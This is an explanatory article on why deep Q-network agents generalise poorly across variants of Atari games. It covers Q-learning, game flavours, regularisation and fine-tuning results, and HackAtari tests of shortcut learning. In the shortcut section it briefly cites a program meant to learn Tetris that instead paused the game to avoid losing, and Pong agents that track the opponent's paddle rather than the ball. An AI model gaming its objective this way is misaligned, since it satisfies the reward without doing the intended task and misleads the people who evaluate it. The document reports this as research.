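# Why deep Q-networks fail to generalise across variants of the same task

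## Deep Q-networks and families of environments

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and collecting rewards instead of copying correct answers. One standard method is the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that takes in a situation, such as a video-game screen, and predicts how much reward will follow from each possible action. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced DQN in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and tested it on seven Atari 2600 games. It did better than all earlier methods on six games and better than an expert human player on three. On Breakout it averaged 168 points, compared with the human's 31.

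Each network earned its score on the game it had trained on, which leaves open what it had learned. Later experiments showed that a DQN can play one version of a game almost perfectly, yet reach only about half the maximum score in a new version where some of the cars vary their speed. Researchers have also tried training agents of this kind on many versions at once, but the agents sometimes learned almost nothing.

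### Q-values and the Q-learning update

Researchers usually model the agent's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In an Atari game, the state is roughly what the screen shows, the actions are joystick moves, and the reward is the change in score.

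The agent tries to maximise its total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every move it is delayed. With γ = 0.9, ten points count as 10 if earned on this move, 9 on the next and 8.1 on the one after. The Q-value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew every Q-value exactly would not need to plan, because it could take the action with the largest Q-value in its current state.

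It does not know them, so it has to estimate. Q-learning, a method much older than deep networks, starts from an identity, the Bellman equation: the Q-value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. After every move the agent checks its estimate against that identity and corrects part of the difference:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

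Here max is the largest value over the next actions a′, and the step size α is the fraction of the error that the agent corrects.

Suppose the agent is in a corridor and keeps its estimates in a table, which gives 2 for stepping right. It steps right, picks up a coin worth 1, and reaches a square where the table gives 3 for going left and 5 for going right. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old estimate is 3.5 too low, so the agent raises it by a tenth of that, to 2.35. A second identical visit would raise it to 2.665, and many more would bring it close to 5.5.

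The 5 in that sum is itself an estimate. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping, and updates of this kind belong to temporal-difference (TD) learning. If the best move from the second square were really worth 3, the corridor entry would take on an error of 1.8, and the entries for squares further back would inherit part of it. With a separate table entry for every state and action, and enough visits to all of them, the estimates converge on the true values despite such errors.

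### From a table to a network

A video game has far too many possible inputs for a table to list. Mnih and colleagues gave their agent the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so each input contained 28,224 numbers. With a table, what the agent learns about one state also has no effect on any other, even one that differs by a single pixel.

DQN puts a network with weights θ in the table's place. The four screens go in and one number per action comes out. Training shrinks the squared difference between the network's prediction and the Q-learning target. In the notation of Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, the loss is, in essence,

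L(θ) = average of [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

where θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights and the average runs over stored moves. The bracket holds the same error as in the corridor. What changes is the reach of each correction. All states share the same weights, so an update for one screen also alters the predictions for other screens. This is how a network can generalise at all, and it is also how learning in one place can spoil an estimate in another. Gradient interference is the name for this side effect, whether it helps or harms.

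Training directly on live play causes problems because consecutive screens are nearly alike and because the current policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) determines which data arrive next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a network that rates moving left as the best action. Its training data then come mostly from the left-hand side, and if the best action switches to moving right, the data shift to the right as well. DQN therefore stores each move (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, which held the most recent million frames in the 2013 experiments, and trains on random batches of 32. Old data remain usable because Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that the target depends on the best next action, not the one the agent took.

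A second difficulty is that if the same weights produce both the prediction and the target, every correction to the prediction also shifts the target. The 2015 version of DQN added a target network, the copy θ⁻, which computes the targets and stays frozen between occasional updates. Neither device is guaranteed to prevent divergence, in which the estimates grow without bound instead of settling. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this can happen in Q-learning with a non-linear network. Mnih and colleagues saw no divergence on their seven games, though they acknowledged that theory did not rule it out.

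The agent also has to try actions it does not currently rate highly, or it would never find out that one of them is better. DQN does this with an ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, which makes a random move with probability ε and otherwise takes the highest-valued action. Mnih and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there for the remaining nine million. The random moves do not depend on which parts of the game the agent already knows.

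DQN is a value-based method, which chooses actions by comparing learned values. Policy-gradient methods train the policy itself. The standard example is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. A PPO network gives a probability for each action. The agent plays for a while, and training then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The expected result comes from a value estimate, which PPO normally trains as well, partly by bootstrapping. A clip on the objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, typically 20 per cent. After a few passes over the data, the agent discards the data and plays again to collect more. Once training ends, PPO chooses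 actions without using its value estimates, whereas a DQN still depends entirely on its own. If a DQN predicts values of 5.0 and 5.1 for two moves, an error of 0.2 in one of them can reverse the choice.

### One task, many variants

An MDP describes one version of one game. To describe a family of versions, researchers use the contextual MDP. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines it as a set of MDPs with the same states and actions, together with a context that picks out one of them. The paper's motivating example is a website whose visitors respond differently depending on their age, location or device. These stay fixed for the whole visit, but the site often cannot see them.

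Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply a version of the idea to games. At the start of each episode (one play-through) the environment draws a context c from a distribution p(c). In a game with generated levels, c is the level seed, the number from which the program builds the level. The context then settles where the agent starts, how the world responds to its actions, what it is paid and what it sees, and it cannot change until the episode ends. Only the set of actions is the same for every c. The objective is an average over the whole family:

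J(π) = average, over contexts c drawn from p(c), of the expected return of policy π in variant c

The agent uses a single policy π for every variant, also called a level, and its score on each variant is weighted by how often that variant occurs. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) also assumes that some policy is optimal on every variant, because the problem can be intractable otherwise. In practice, the agent trains on a limited set of variants. A zero-shot test then runs it on unseen variants with no further learning.

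How well an agent generalises depends heavily on whether it can observe the context c. In most video-game families, the agent sees the screen but not the seed, so part of the true state is hidden even when the screen shows everything else. Hallak and colleagues designed a procedure for this situation that infers the context early in each episode and then plays accordingly. A DQN that sees only the last four screens has little information for inferring the context.

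Variants can differ in appearance (colours, sprites, objects that the game hides), layout (where the walls, platforms and enemies are), dynamics (how fast things move, what a collision does) and the agent's starting point. In the formal model, the function that turns a state into a screen determines appearance, and the transition probabilities determine dynamics. Layout and starting point are both part of the distribution of initial states, so Kirk and colleagues count them together as variation in the state. They also list variation in the reward, which matters less when all variants share a goal. Of the 55 test environments in their survey, 42 vary the state and 29 the appearance, but only 19 vary the dynamics, which are harder to program changes to than layout or appearance.

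One switch can change several of these at once. In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, one alternative mode adds buses, increases traffic in some lanes and speeds up every vehicle. A bad score in that mode does not by itself show which change caused it.

### Two failures, and a measure that can miss one of them

The first kind of failure on a family of environments is transfer failure, in which an agent learns one or a few variants and plays badly on the rest. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default version of Freeway for 50 million frames, then tested it on a version with identical sprites in which some cars speed up and slow down. It scored 15.8, while a DQN trained from scratch on the second version scored 29.9. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, observe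 that deep reinforcement learning policies in general often perform poorly when the environment's parameters change. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning from varied contexts among the problems for which the field still has no principled approach.

An agent can also fail in training, playing badly even on the many variants it trains on. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They tested Rainbow on it, a version of DQN with six added improvements, developed on Atari games. With its default settings, Rainbow struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour. It was trained and tested on the full range of levels, so unfamiliar levels could not explain the failure. Ehrenberg, Kirk and colleagues (2022) found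 in *A Study of Off-Policy Learning in Environments with Procedural Content Generation* that some popular techniques that had improved DQN on Atari did not carry over to Procgen.

The usual way to fix a transfer failure is to train on more variants, and this works with PPO. Cobbe and colleagues found that PPO agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels, and less as the sets grew. Training on more variants does little for an agent that cannot learn from a large set.

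The common yardstick is the generalisation gap:

gap = average score on the training variants − average score on unseen variants

A small gap between training and test scores doesn't show that an agent plays well. An agent that scores 9 on its training levels and 5 on new ones has a gap of 4, while one that scores 2 on both has a gap of 0 but plays much worse. Kirk and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both illustrate this with an agent that acts at random, which has no gap. An agent that learns little in training can therefore have a gap close to zero, which is why Cobbe and colleagues saw small gaps in some Procgen games. The gap is also zero by definition when the training and test levels are the same, as in the Rainbow experiment.

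The gap is also misleading when one variant is harder or offers fewer points than another, since even a perfect agent would score lower on it. The from-scratch score in the Freeway experiment avoids this problem because it measures what the same algorithm can reach on the same variant. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging agents by their test scores first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate two algorithms with nearly equal test scores.

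The action space cannot explain either failure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DQN-style methods are poorly suited to continuous actions or very large sets of discrete ones, but Procgen has 15 discrete actions and no Atari game has more than 18.

Several explanations remain, and more than one may be right. The network may overfit, basing its values on details of the training variants that are irrelevant to how to play. Two levels may look the same on screen but have different rewards ahead, so no single prediction is right for both. The agent may explore too little to visit the states it will face in an unseen variant. Progress on one variant or source of reward may slow or undo progress on another, an effect known as reward interference. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that very diverse levels make the network's updates too noisy for stable learning. The TD update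 itself may also be at fault, because it builds its targets from the network's own predictions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) suggests that the problem is value estimates growing too large as they are updated from one another.

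## Atari game modes: training on one version of a game and testing on others

The Atari 2600 console had two switches, one for game mode and one for difficulty, that altered the game on a cartridge. Depending on the game, they could add traffic, hide the enemies or widen the player's ship. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues added both switches to the Arcade Learning Environment, the emulator used in most Atari research, and called each combination of mode and difficulty a flavour. Farebrother and colleagues used these flavours for their Freeway test and eight others in a 2018 paper, which they revised in 2020.

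Forty-eight games have more than one flavour, with 414 flavours between them. The console's limited hardware kept designers from making the flavours of one game very different from each other. The designers wrote the flavours to entertain people, decades before anyone trained a network on them, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit an algorithm. Farebrother and colleagues still had to choose which flavours to use, and they took 13 from four games. The main drawback is that each game has fewer than ten flavours on average. Researchers still use flavours. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, draws on modes of Freeway and Space Invaders.

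### Nine tests on four games

In Freeway the player steers a chicken across ten lanes of traffic as often as possible in a little over two minutes. A collision knocks the chicken back one lane, but on difficulty 1 it sends the chicken all the way back to the kerb. Mode 4 keeps the default traffic but lets some cars vary their speed, while mode 1 adds buses and makes the traffic faster and denser. In Hero the player works through a maze of caves to rescue a miner, then moves on to another maze. Mode 1 starts the player at level 5, and mode 2 starts at a later level.

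Mode 12 of Breakout hides the bricks, which flash briefly when the ball hits them and then vanish. In mode 1 of Space Invaders, the shields above the player slide from side to side, and difficulty 1 widens the player's ship, which makes it easier to hit. Mode 9 hides the aliens until the player shoots one.

Farebrother and colleagues trained a DQN on the default flavour of each game for 50 million frames. The agent chose one action every five frames, making 10 million decisions in total. The emulator repeated the previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25, which makes it harder to win by replaying a fixed sequence of moves. The researchers then stopped training, ran 100 episodes in each of the other flavours, and averaged the results over five separately trained agents. For comparison, they trained new agents on each test flavour for 50 million frames. They also recorded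 the best score from repeating a single action throughout.

| Flavour | Best single action, repeated | DQN trained on the default | DQN trained on this flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, default | 23.0 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | 7.5 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hero, default | 150 | 9,034 | 9,034 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 76 | 82 | 1,425 |
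| Hero, mode 2 | 12 | 34 | 326 |
| Breakout, default | 2.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | 1.8 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, default | 244 | 699 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | 193 | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 181 | 140 | 699 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | 175 | 179 | 518 |

In eight of the nine tests, the agent trained on the default flavour did worse than the one trained from scratch, usually by a wide margin. The exception was Freeway's mode 1 on difficulty 1, where neither agent crossed the road more than once in several games.

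The failures look worse when compared with the scores from repeating a single action. In Freeway's mode 1, an agent that always makes the same move (presumably up) scores 5.0, while the trained DQN scored 0.2. In Space Invaders with moving shields and a wider ship, the DQN also scored lower than a repeated action, and with invisible aliens it scored only slightly higher. Transfer was best in Breakout, where hiding the bricks does not change the ball or the paddle, so an agent that has learned to return the ball can keep doing so.

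The result for Hero is harder to interpret. The agent trained on the default flavour could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4, but it scored almost nothing when it started at level 5, which adds few new game mechanics. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that it had memorised routes through the early levels. But it had also never seen the level 5 maze, so we can't tell from this score alone whether it had memorised routes or learned sound skills that fail on unfamiliar screens.

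Value-based agents may be particularly weak here. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) point out that a Q-value depends on everything that happens afterwards, so a change in the game's dynamics in a few situations can shift the correct Q-values in many others. In Freeway, with a discount factor of 0.99, a point 50 decisions away is worth 0.61 now. If heavier traffic doubles the time a crossing takes, the same point is worth 0.37. The correct value changes on every screen along the way, even where moving up is still the right choice.

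### Scores that rise and then fall

A score near zero on a new flavour could mean that the agent never learned anything useful for it. To check this, Farebrother and colleagues saved the network every 500,000 frames during training on the default flavour and tested each saved copy on the other flavours. In Freeway's mode 1, the score rose and then fell at both difficulties, while in mode 4 it rose and levelled off.

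The same curve is common in supervised learning. Performance on test data improves while the network learns what the training and test data have in common, then declines once the network starts to fit peculiarities of the training data. The decline is the evidence for overfitting, because the agent's score would have stayed near zero throughout if mode 1 had simply been too unfamiliar.

The scores for always moving up suggest how this could happen in Freeway. This strategy earns 23 points in the default flavour and 5 in mode 1. To get from 23 to 31, the agent has to learn when to wait and when to dodge, and it learns this from cars of one density and one set of speeds. In mode 1, the same pauses would come at the wrong moments. This is a guess, since Farebrother and colleagues did not analyse individual decisions, but it fits their view that the agent was refining its policy for one flavour.

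They saw the pronounced rise and fall only in Freeway. The other three games did not show it clearly, which they attributed to more complex dynamics and gameplay. The evidence for overfitting is therefore good for Freeway but much weaker for Hero, Breakout and Space Invaders, where the test scores show only a large drop.

### Dropout and weight penalties

Supervised learning has standard treatments for overfitting, and researchers had rarely applied them to value-based agents. Farebrother and colleagues tried two. A weight penalty, or ℓ2 regularisation, adds a cost for large weights to the DQN loss L(θ):

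L(θ) + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a weight stays large only where it reduces the prediction error by enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. Dropout sets a random fraction of the network's units to zero at each training pass, which makes the network less likely to base a prediction on only a few of them.

The researchers tested five strengths each of dropout and the weight penalty, separately and together, on Freeway. The weight penalty helped in mode 1 but hardly in mode 4, while moderate dropout helped in both. Too much dropout left the agent's score flat, perhaps because the network came to favour one action or sequence of actions whatever the state. For all four games, they used a weight penalty of λ = 0.0001, with dropout rates of 5 per cent in the three convolutional layers, which process the image, and 10 per cent in the layer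 after them.

With regularisation, scores rose on seven of the nine test flavours. Freeway rose from 0.2 to 5.8 in mode 1 and from 15.8 to 20.6 in mode 4. Space Invaders with moving shields rose from 259 to 456, though with a standard deviation of 221 across the five runs. Scores fell on the other two flavours, from 34 to 30 in Hero's mode 2 and from 43.4 to 31.0 in Breakout.

Even with its gain in Freeway's mode 1, the regularised agent scores only 5.8, close to the 5.0 for repeating one action. On difficulty 1, the corresponding scores are 4.4 and 4.2. The agent may have learned little that works in heavy traffic beyond moving up. Freeway is also not a clean test of the method, because Farebrother and colleagues compared settings by their scores in modes 1 and 4, which are among the flavours they report.

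Breakout shows that a weak agent can have a small generalisation gap. Regularisation cut the agent's score on the default flavour from 72.5 to 34.1. The regularised agent scored 31.0 with hidden bricks, so the gap shrank from about 29 points to 3, but the agent played worse on both flavours. Some of the loss came from slower learning, because the regularised agent reached 66.4 on the default flavour after 100 million frames. Farebrother and colleagues accepted lower training scores in exchange for adaptability, and they concluded that regularisation alone does not make a DQN's policy carry over to other flavours.

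### Starting from a trained network

They had more success when they let the agent keep learning. They fine-tuned both the plain and the regularised network, starting from the weights learned on the default flavour and training for another 50 million frames on a new one. The fairest comparison is with an agent trained for 100 million frames on the new flavour alone, since all three had seen the same amount of play.

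| Flavour | Plain network, fine-tuned | Regularised network, fine-tuned | From scratch, 100 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 4 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| Hero, mode 1 | 497 | 4,105 | 5,027 |
| Hero, mode 2 | 93 | 211 | 324 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | 926 | 1,034 | 980 |
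| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | 799 | 920 | 907 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | 574 | 583 | 568 |

The regularised network did better than the plain one on every flavour, and it beat training from scratch on six of nine. In Space Invaders, the margins over training from scratch were small. The method saves more frames when there are many flavours to learn, because the 50 million frames of training on the default are needed only once. Learning two new flavours takes 150 million frames in total, compared with 200 million for two agents trained from scratch for 100 million each.

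Freeway's mode 1 shows by far the largest gain, but general visual features probably explain little of it. Farebrother and colleagues also kept only the early layers of the regularised network and reset the rest to random values. After 50 million frames in mode 1, the agent scored 0.7 with only the three convolutional layers kept, 4.9 with one more layer, and 25.4 with the whole network. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the last layer, which turns features into a value for each action.

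The researchers' explanation of the plain network's gains in mode 1 fits this result. An agent making random moves there almost never crosses the road, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from. A network that already prefers moving up crosses now and then, collects points, and improves. If that is right, fine-tuning in mode 1 mainly solved an exploration problem. In Hero's mode 2, by contrast, keeping only the convolutional layers scored 455, better than fine-tuning the whole network (211) or training from scratch (324).

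### Training from scratch as a ceiling

Farebrother and colleagues describe the score of a DQN trained from scratch as, in theory, an upper bound on what DQN can achieve in a flavour, but their own results exceed it. In Freeway's mode 1 on difficulty 1, agents trained from scratch scored 0.0 after 50 million frames, while repeating a single action scored 4.2 and the fine-tuned network scored 25.4. On difficulty 0, agents trained from scratch averaged 4.8 with a standard deviation of 9.3, roughly what one successful run and four failures would produce. These averages mostly reflect how seldom a DQN starts learning in heavy traffic. They are poor estimates of how well it could play there, so dividing 0.2 by 4.8 to measure transfer makes little sense.

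Rusu and colleagues provide a better baseline for judging transfer. They used Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns and includes several of Rainbow's improvements, and trained it separately on all 72 variants of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway for 200 million steps each. In Freeway's mode 1, the agent trained from scratch scored 25.8, so the mode is learnable, but the agent trained on the default flavour scored 0.4. The failure to transfer is therefore real, and the from-scratch score makes it clearer than it was in the 2018 results. In mode 4, the pattern was almost the same as in 2018, with the transferred agent scoring 18.3 and the agent trained from scratch scoring 33.3.

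Because the original designers combined a handful of modifications in every possible way, Rusu and colleagues could also examine each modification by itself:

| Single change from the default | Trained on the default | Trained on this variant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: collision sends chicken to the kerb | 33.1 | 33.1 | 100% |
| Freeway: cars vary their speed | 18.3 | 33.3 | 55% |
| Freeway: thicker traffic (mode 1) | 0.4 | 25.8 | 1% |
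| Space Invaders: zigzagging bombs | 1,243 | 2,250 | 55% |
| Space Invaders: invisible aliens | 278 | 838 | 33% |
| Space Invaders: moving shields | 427 | 1,656 | 26% |
| Space Invaders: faster bombs | 260 | 1,783 | 15% |
| Space Invaders: wider ship | 106 | 1,939 | 5% |
| Breakout: paddle a quarter narrower | 86 | 156 | 55% |
| Breakout: invisible bricks | 22 | 247 | 9% |
| Breakout: timed game | 117 | 72 | 163% |

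How different a variant looks to a person does not reliably predict how far the score will fall. The Space Invaders agent lost about 95 per cent of the attainable score when its ship was made slightly wider, more than it lost when every alien was made invisible. The harsher collision rule in Freeway did not lower the score, probably because an agent that already avoids cars rarely triggers it. Scores can also drop when a variant is easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports large drops on simplified versions of the training games.

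Invisible bricks hurt this agent far more than they hurt the 2018 DQN, which scored 43.4 of an attainable 67.6 points. The newer agent was much stronger on the default game but scored fewer points than the DQN when the bricks were invisible. A stronger player may aim at particular bricks, so its score may drop more when it cannot see them. The algorithms and training lengths differ too much for a firm conclusion.

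In the timed version of Breakout, the ball and bricks behave as in the default game, but the display shows seconds where the score used to be. The agent trained on the default game did better on this version than agents trained on it from scratch, so even 200 million steps of training on a game do not guarantee the best achievable score. Rusu and colleagues say that their agents trained from scratch are generally not near-optimal. They also report the best three agents from a search over training settings, which tends to inflate the scores. A score from scratch is a useful reference when it is well above what repeating a single action earns, but it still measures only one algorithm with one amount of training.

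### Pretraining on several flavours

Rusu and colleagues also tested every trained agent on every other variant of its game, and the agent trained on the default variant was often not the one that transferred best. When they picked the three best source agents for each variant and let one of them, chosen at random, play each episode, the median score was more than 40 per cent of the from-scratch score in all three games. That beat the agent trained on the default variant, though finding the three best agents requires some play on the new variant. The obvious next step was to train one agent on several variants at once.

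Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, pretrained an agent called IMPALA on several flavours of a single Atari game and then fine-tuned it on flavours it had never seen. Staying within one game limits the interference that arises when a network learns unrelated tasks together. They held the total amount of pretraining data fixed, so an agent trained on more flavours got less data from each.

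Agents trained on more flavours still generalised better, and their advantage could last through 200 million frames of fine-tuning on the new flavour. The workshop version of *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that the advantage could even be larger after fine-tuning than in the zero-shot test, and suggests that scores after fine-tuning may be the better measure of generalisation. That measure suits a study of learned features, but it is less useful to anyone who needs an agent to handle a new variant immediately.

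Taiga and colleagues also found that larger networks became critical for good performance as the number of pretraining flavours grew, although small networks had remained popular for Atari. The 2018 experiments used a small network and a single training flavour, so part of what looked like a limit of deep reinforcement learning may have come from that set-up.

This study cannot show whether it was also a limit of DQN, because IMPALA is an actor-critic method, not a value-based one. One output of its network, the actor, gives the probability of each action, as in PPO. Another, the critic, estimates values that are used only in training.

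Later work has applied large-scale training to value-based agents. *Stop Regressing* (2024) follows the design of Taiga and colleagues, training Q-networks of several sizes on 63 variants of Asteroids and 29 of Space Invaders for 15 billion frames. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022) describes a single Q-network that learned 40 Atari games from stored play. The stored play averaged 51 per cent of human level, and the trained network reached 78 per cent. Pretraining also let the network quickly learn new variants of a game it had trained on.

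That network needed several changes to the DQN recipe, including a much larger image-processing network and a limit on the size of its internal features. It also predicted a distribution of returns, because the usual squared error did much worse when one network had to learn many games. The researchers suspect that values in different games span different ranges, so updates for one game disturb the predictions for another. They also gave the network a separate output layer for each game, which identifies the game being played. A DQN that moves between flavours of Freeway has to infer the flavour from the screen.

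## Simplified Atari games: agents that rely on shortcuts

Most of the Atari flavours that Farebrother and colleagues tested make a game harder, so some drop in score is expected. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by making games easier. An agent that has learned to cross a road should find it easier when the cars stand still. If its score falls, extra difficulty cannot be the reason, and the agent has probably learned something other than how to cross a road.

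Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns a rule that works on its training data but fails when conditions change, although the task stays the same. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the pattern in image recognition, language processing and reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a program that was meant to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game so that it could not lose.

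### Editing the console's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers cannot rewrite the rules directly. But a running game keeps its current state in the console's memory, and earlier work had identified which memory cells hold the position, colour or visibility of many objects. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) describes a tool of the same name that overwrites these cells, either at every step or when an episode starts, and can also change the reward.

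In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the ten cars, and HackAtari can turn every car black by setting them all to 0. Cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, so HackAtari can also give them all the same speed. In another version, the cars stay visible but never move. In Space Invaders, HackAtari shifts the shields above the player sideways by one or three pixels.

Pong took more work to modify. Memory cells 21 and 50 both hold the height of the opponent's paddle, but the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step, so only changing cell 21 has any effect. In the Lazy Enemy version, HackAtari compares the ball's position with its position one step earlier to find its direction. While the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to the height where it last hit the ball. The opponent starts moving again once the agent has returned the ball.

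### How a Pong agent can follow the wrong object

In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle constantly follows the height of the ball, so the two heights are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at height 40 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 100. The opponent's paddle has followed the ball, so it is also near 100 by then. The agent can therefore hit the ball by moving level with either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

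Following the ball and following the opponent's paddle earn a DQN the same rewards, and therefore produce the same training targets. A network that gives "down" the highest Q-value whenever the opponent's paddle is lower than its own can fit those targets about as well as one that uses the ball, so the loss does little to favour using the ball. The paddle is also larger, which may make it easier to learn from, though this is a guess.

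In Lazy Enemy, the opponent stays at 40 while the ball travels to 100. An agent that follows the ball still returns it, but one that follows the opponent's paddle stays near 40 and misses. The ball moves by the same physics as before and is just as easy for the agent to see.

Researchers suspected this shortcut before HackAtari. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball with agents whose opponent tracked it only as it approached. Those whose opponent always tracked the ball learned a better policy and often won with the full 21 points. The researchers thought these agents might be using the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position, and judged them unsuitable for playing against people. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported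 the shortcut directly, finding that agents could no longer catch the ball when the opponent was hidden or moved differently.

In the original game, neither the score nor a common diagnostic tool reveals that an agent relies on shortcuts. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a PPO agent that reaches the maximum score and chooses the right action. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a decision, mark both paddles and the ball. Delfosse and colleagues point out that an observer would expect the same from an agent that understands the game, because a map shows that an object matters but not how the network uses it.

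*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) says that a small change in the opponent's behaviour can completely disrupt a standard DQN's play in Pong. Varying the opponent during training breaks the link between its paddle and the ball, and the paper reports more robust play as a result.

### Agents and people on the same changes

Blüml and colleagues tested six agents that learn from pixels. Four are value-based: DQN, C51 (which predicts a distribution of returns), i-DQN (which learns several successive Bellman updates at once) and Munchausen DQN (which adds a term that favours less predictable play). The other two, PPO and IMPALA, are policy-gradient agents. All six trained only on the original games, generally for 200 million frames. The researchers trained PPO themselves and used published networks for the other five.

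They also tested PPO agents that receive information about the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. Those that take in masks or layers marking the objects' positions were trained for only 40 million frames.

The study covers 17 games. The paper gives a total of 50 game configurations, but its score tables list 32 changes, which makes 49 with the original games. Each agent played 30 episodes per configuration, ten with each of three random seeds. The researchers report the interquartile mean (IQM), the average of the middle half of the scores.

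To find out whether the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the results of 128. Each person was assigned one of 15 games and one change to it. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes that counted, and then played the changed version for another 15. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores.

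The table shows each score before and after the change. Pong and Boxing scores are the difference between the two sides' points, so they can be negative. A dash means there was no C51 result.

| Game and change | DQN | C51 | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 867 → 71 | – | 666 → 529 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 7,766 → 81,812 | 4,017 → 6,269 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
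| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 1,064 → 0 | – | 1,291 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 34 → 41 | 46 → 37 | 42 → 26 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
| Boxing: red player | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 96 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout: red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 259 → 8 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: stopped cars | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
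| Frostbite: ice floes in easier positions | 5,431 → 198 | 5,165 → 22 | 6,198 → 0 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | – | 3,667 → 328 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong: Lazy Enemy | 19 → −15 | 5 → −13 | 19 → −18 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
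| River Raid: restricted firing | 14,030 → 757 | – | 11,251 → 1,573 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 123,623 → 0 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | – | 3,225 → 1,037 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
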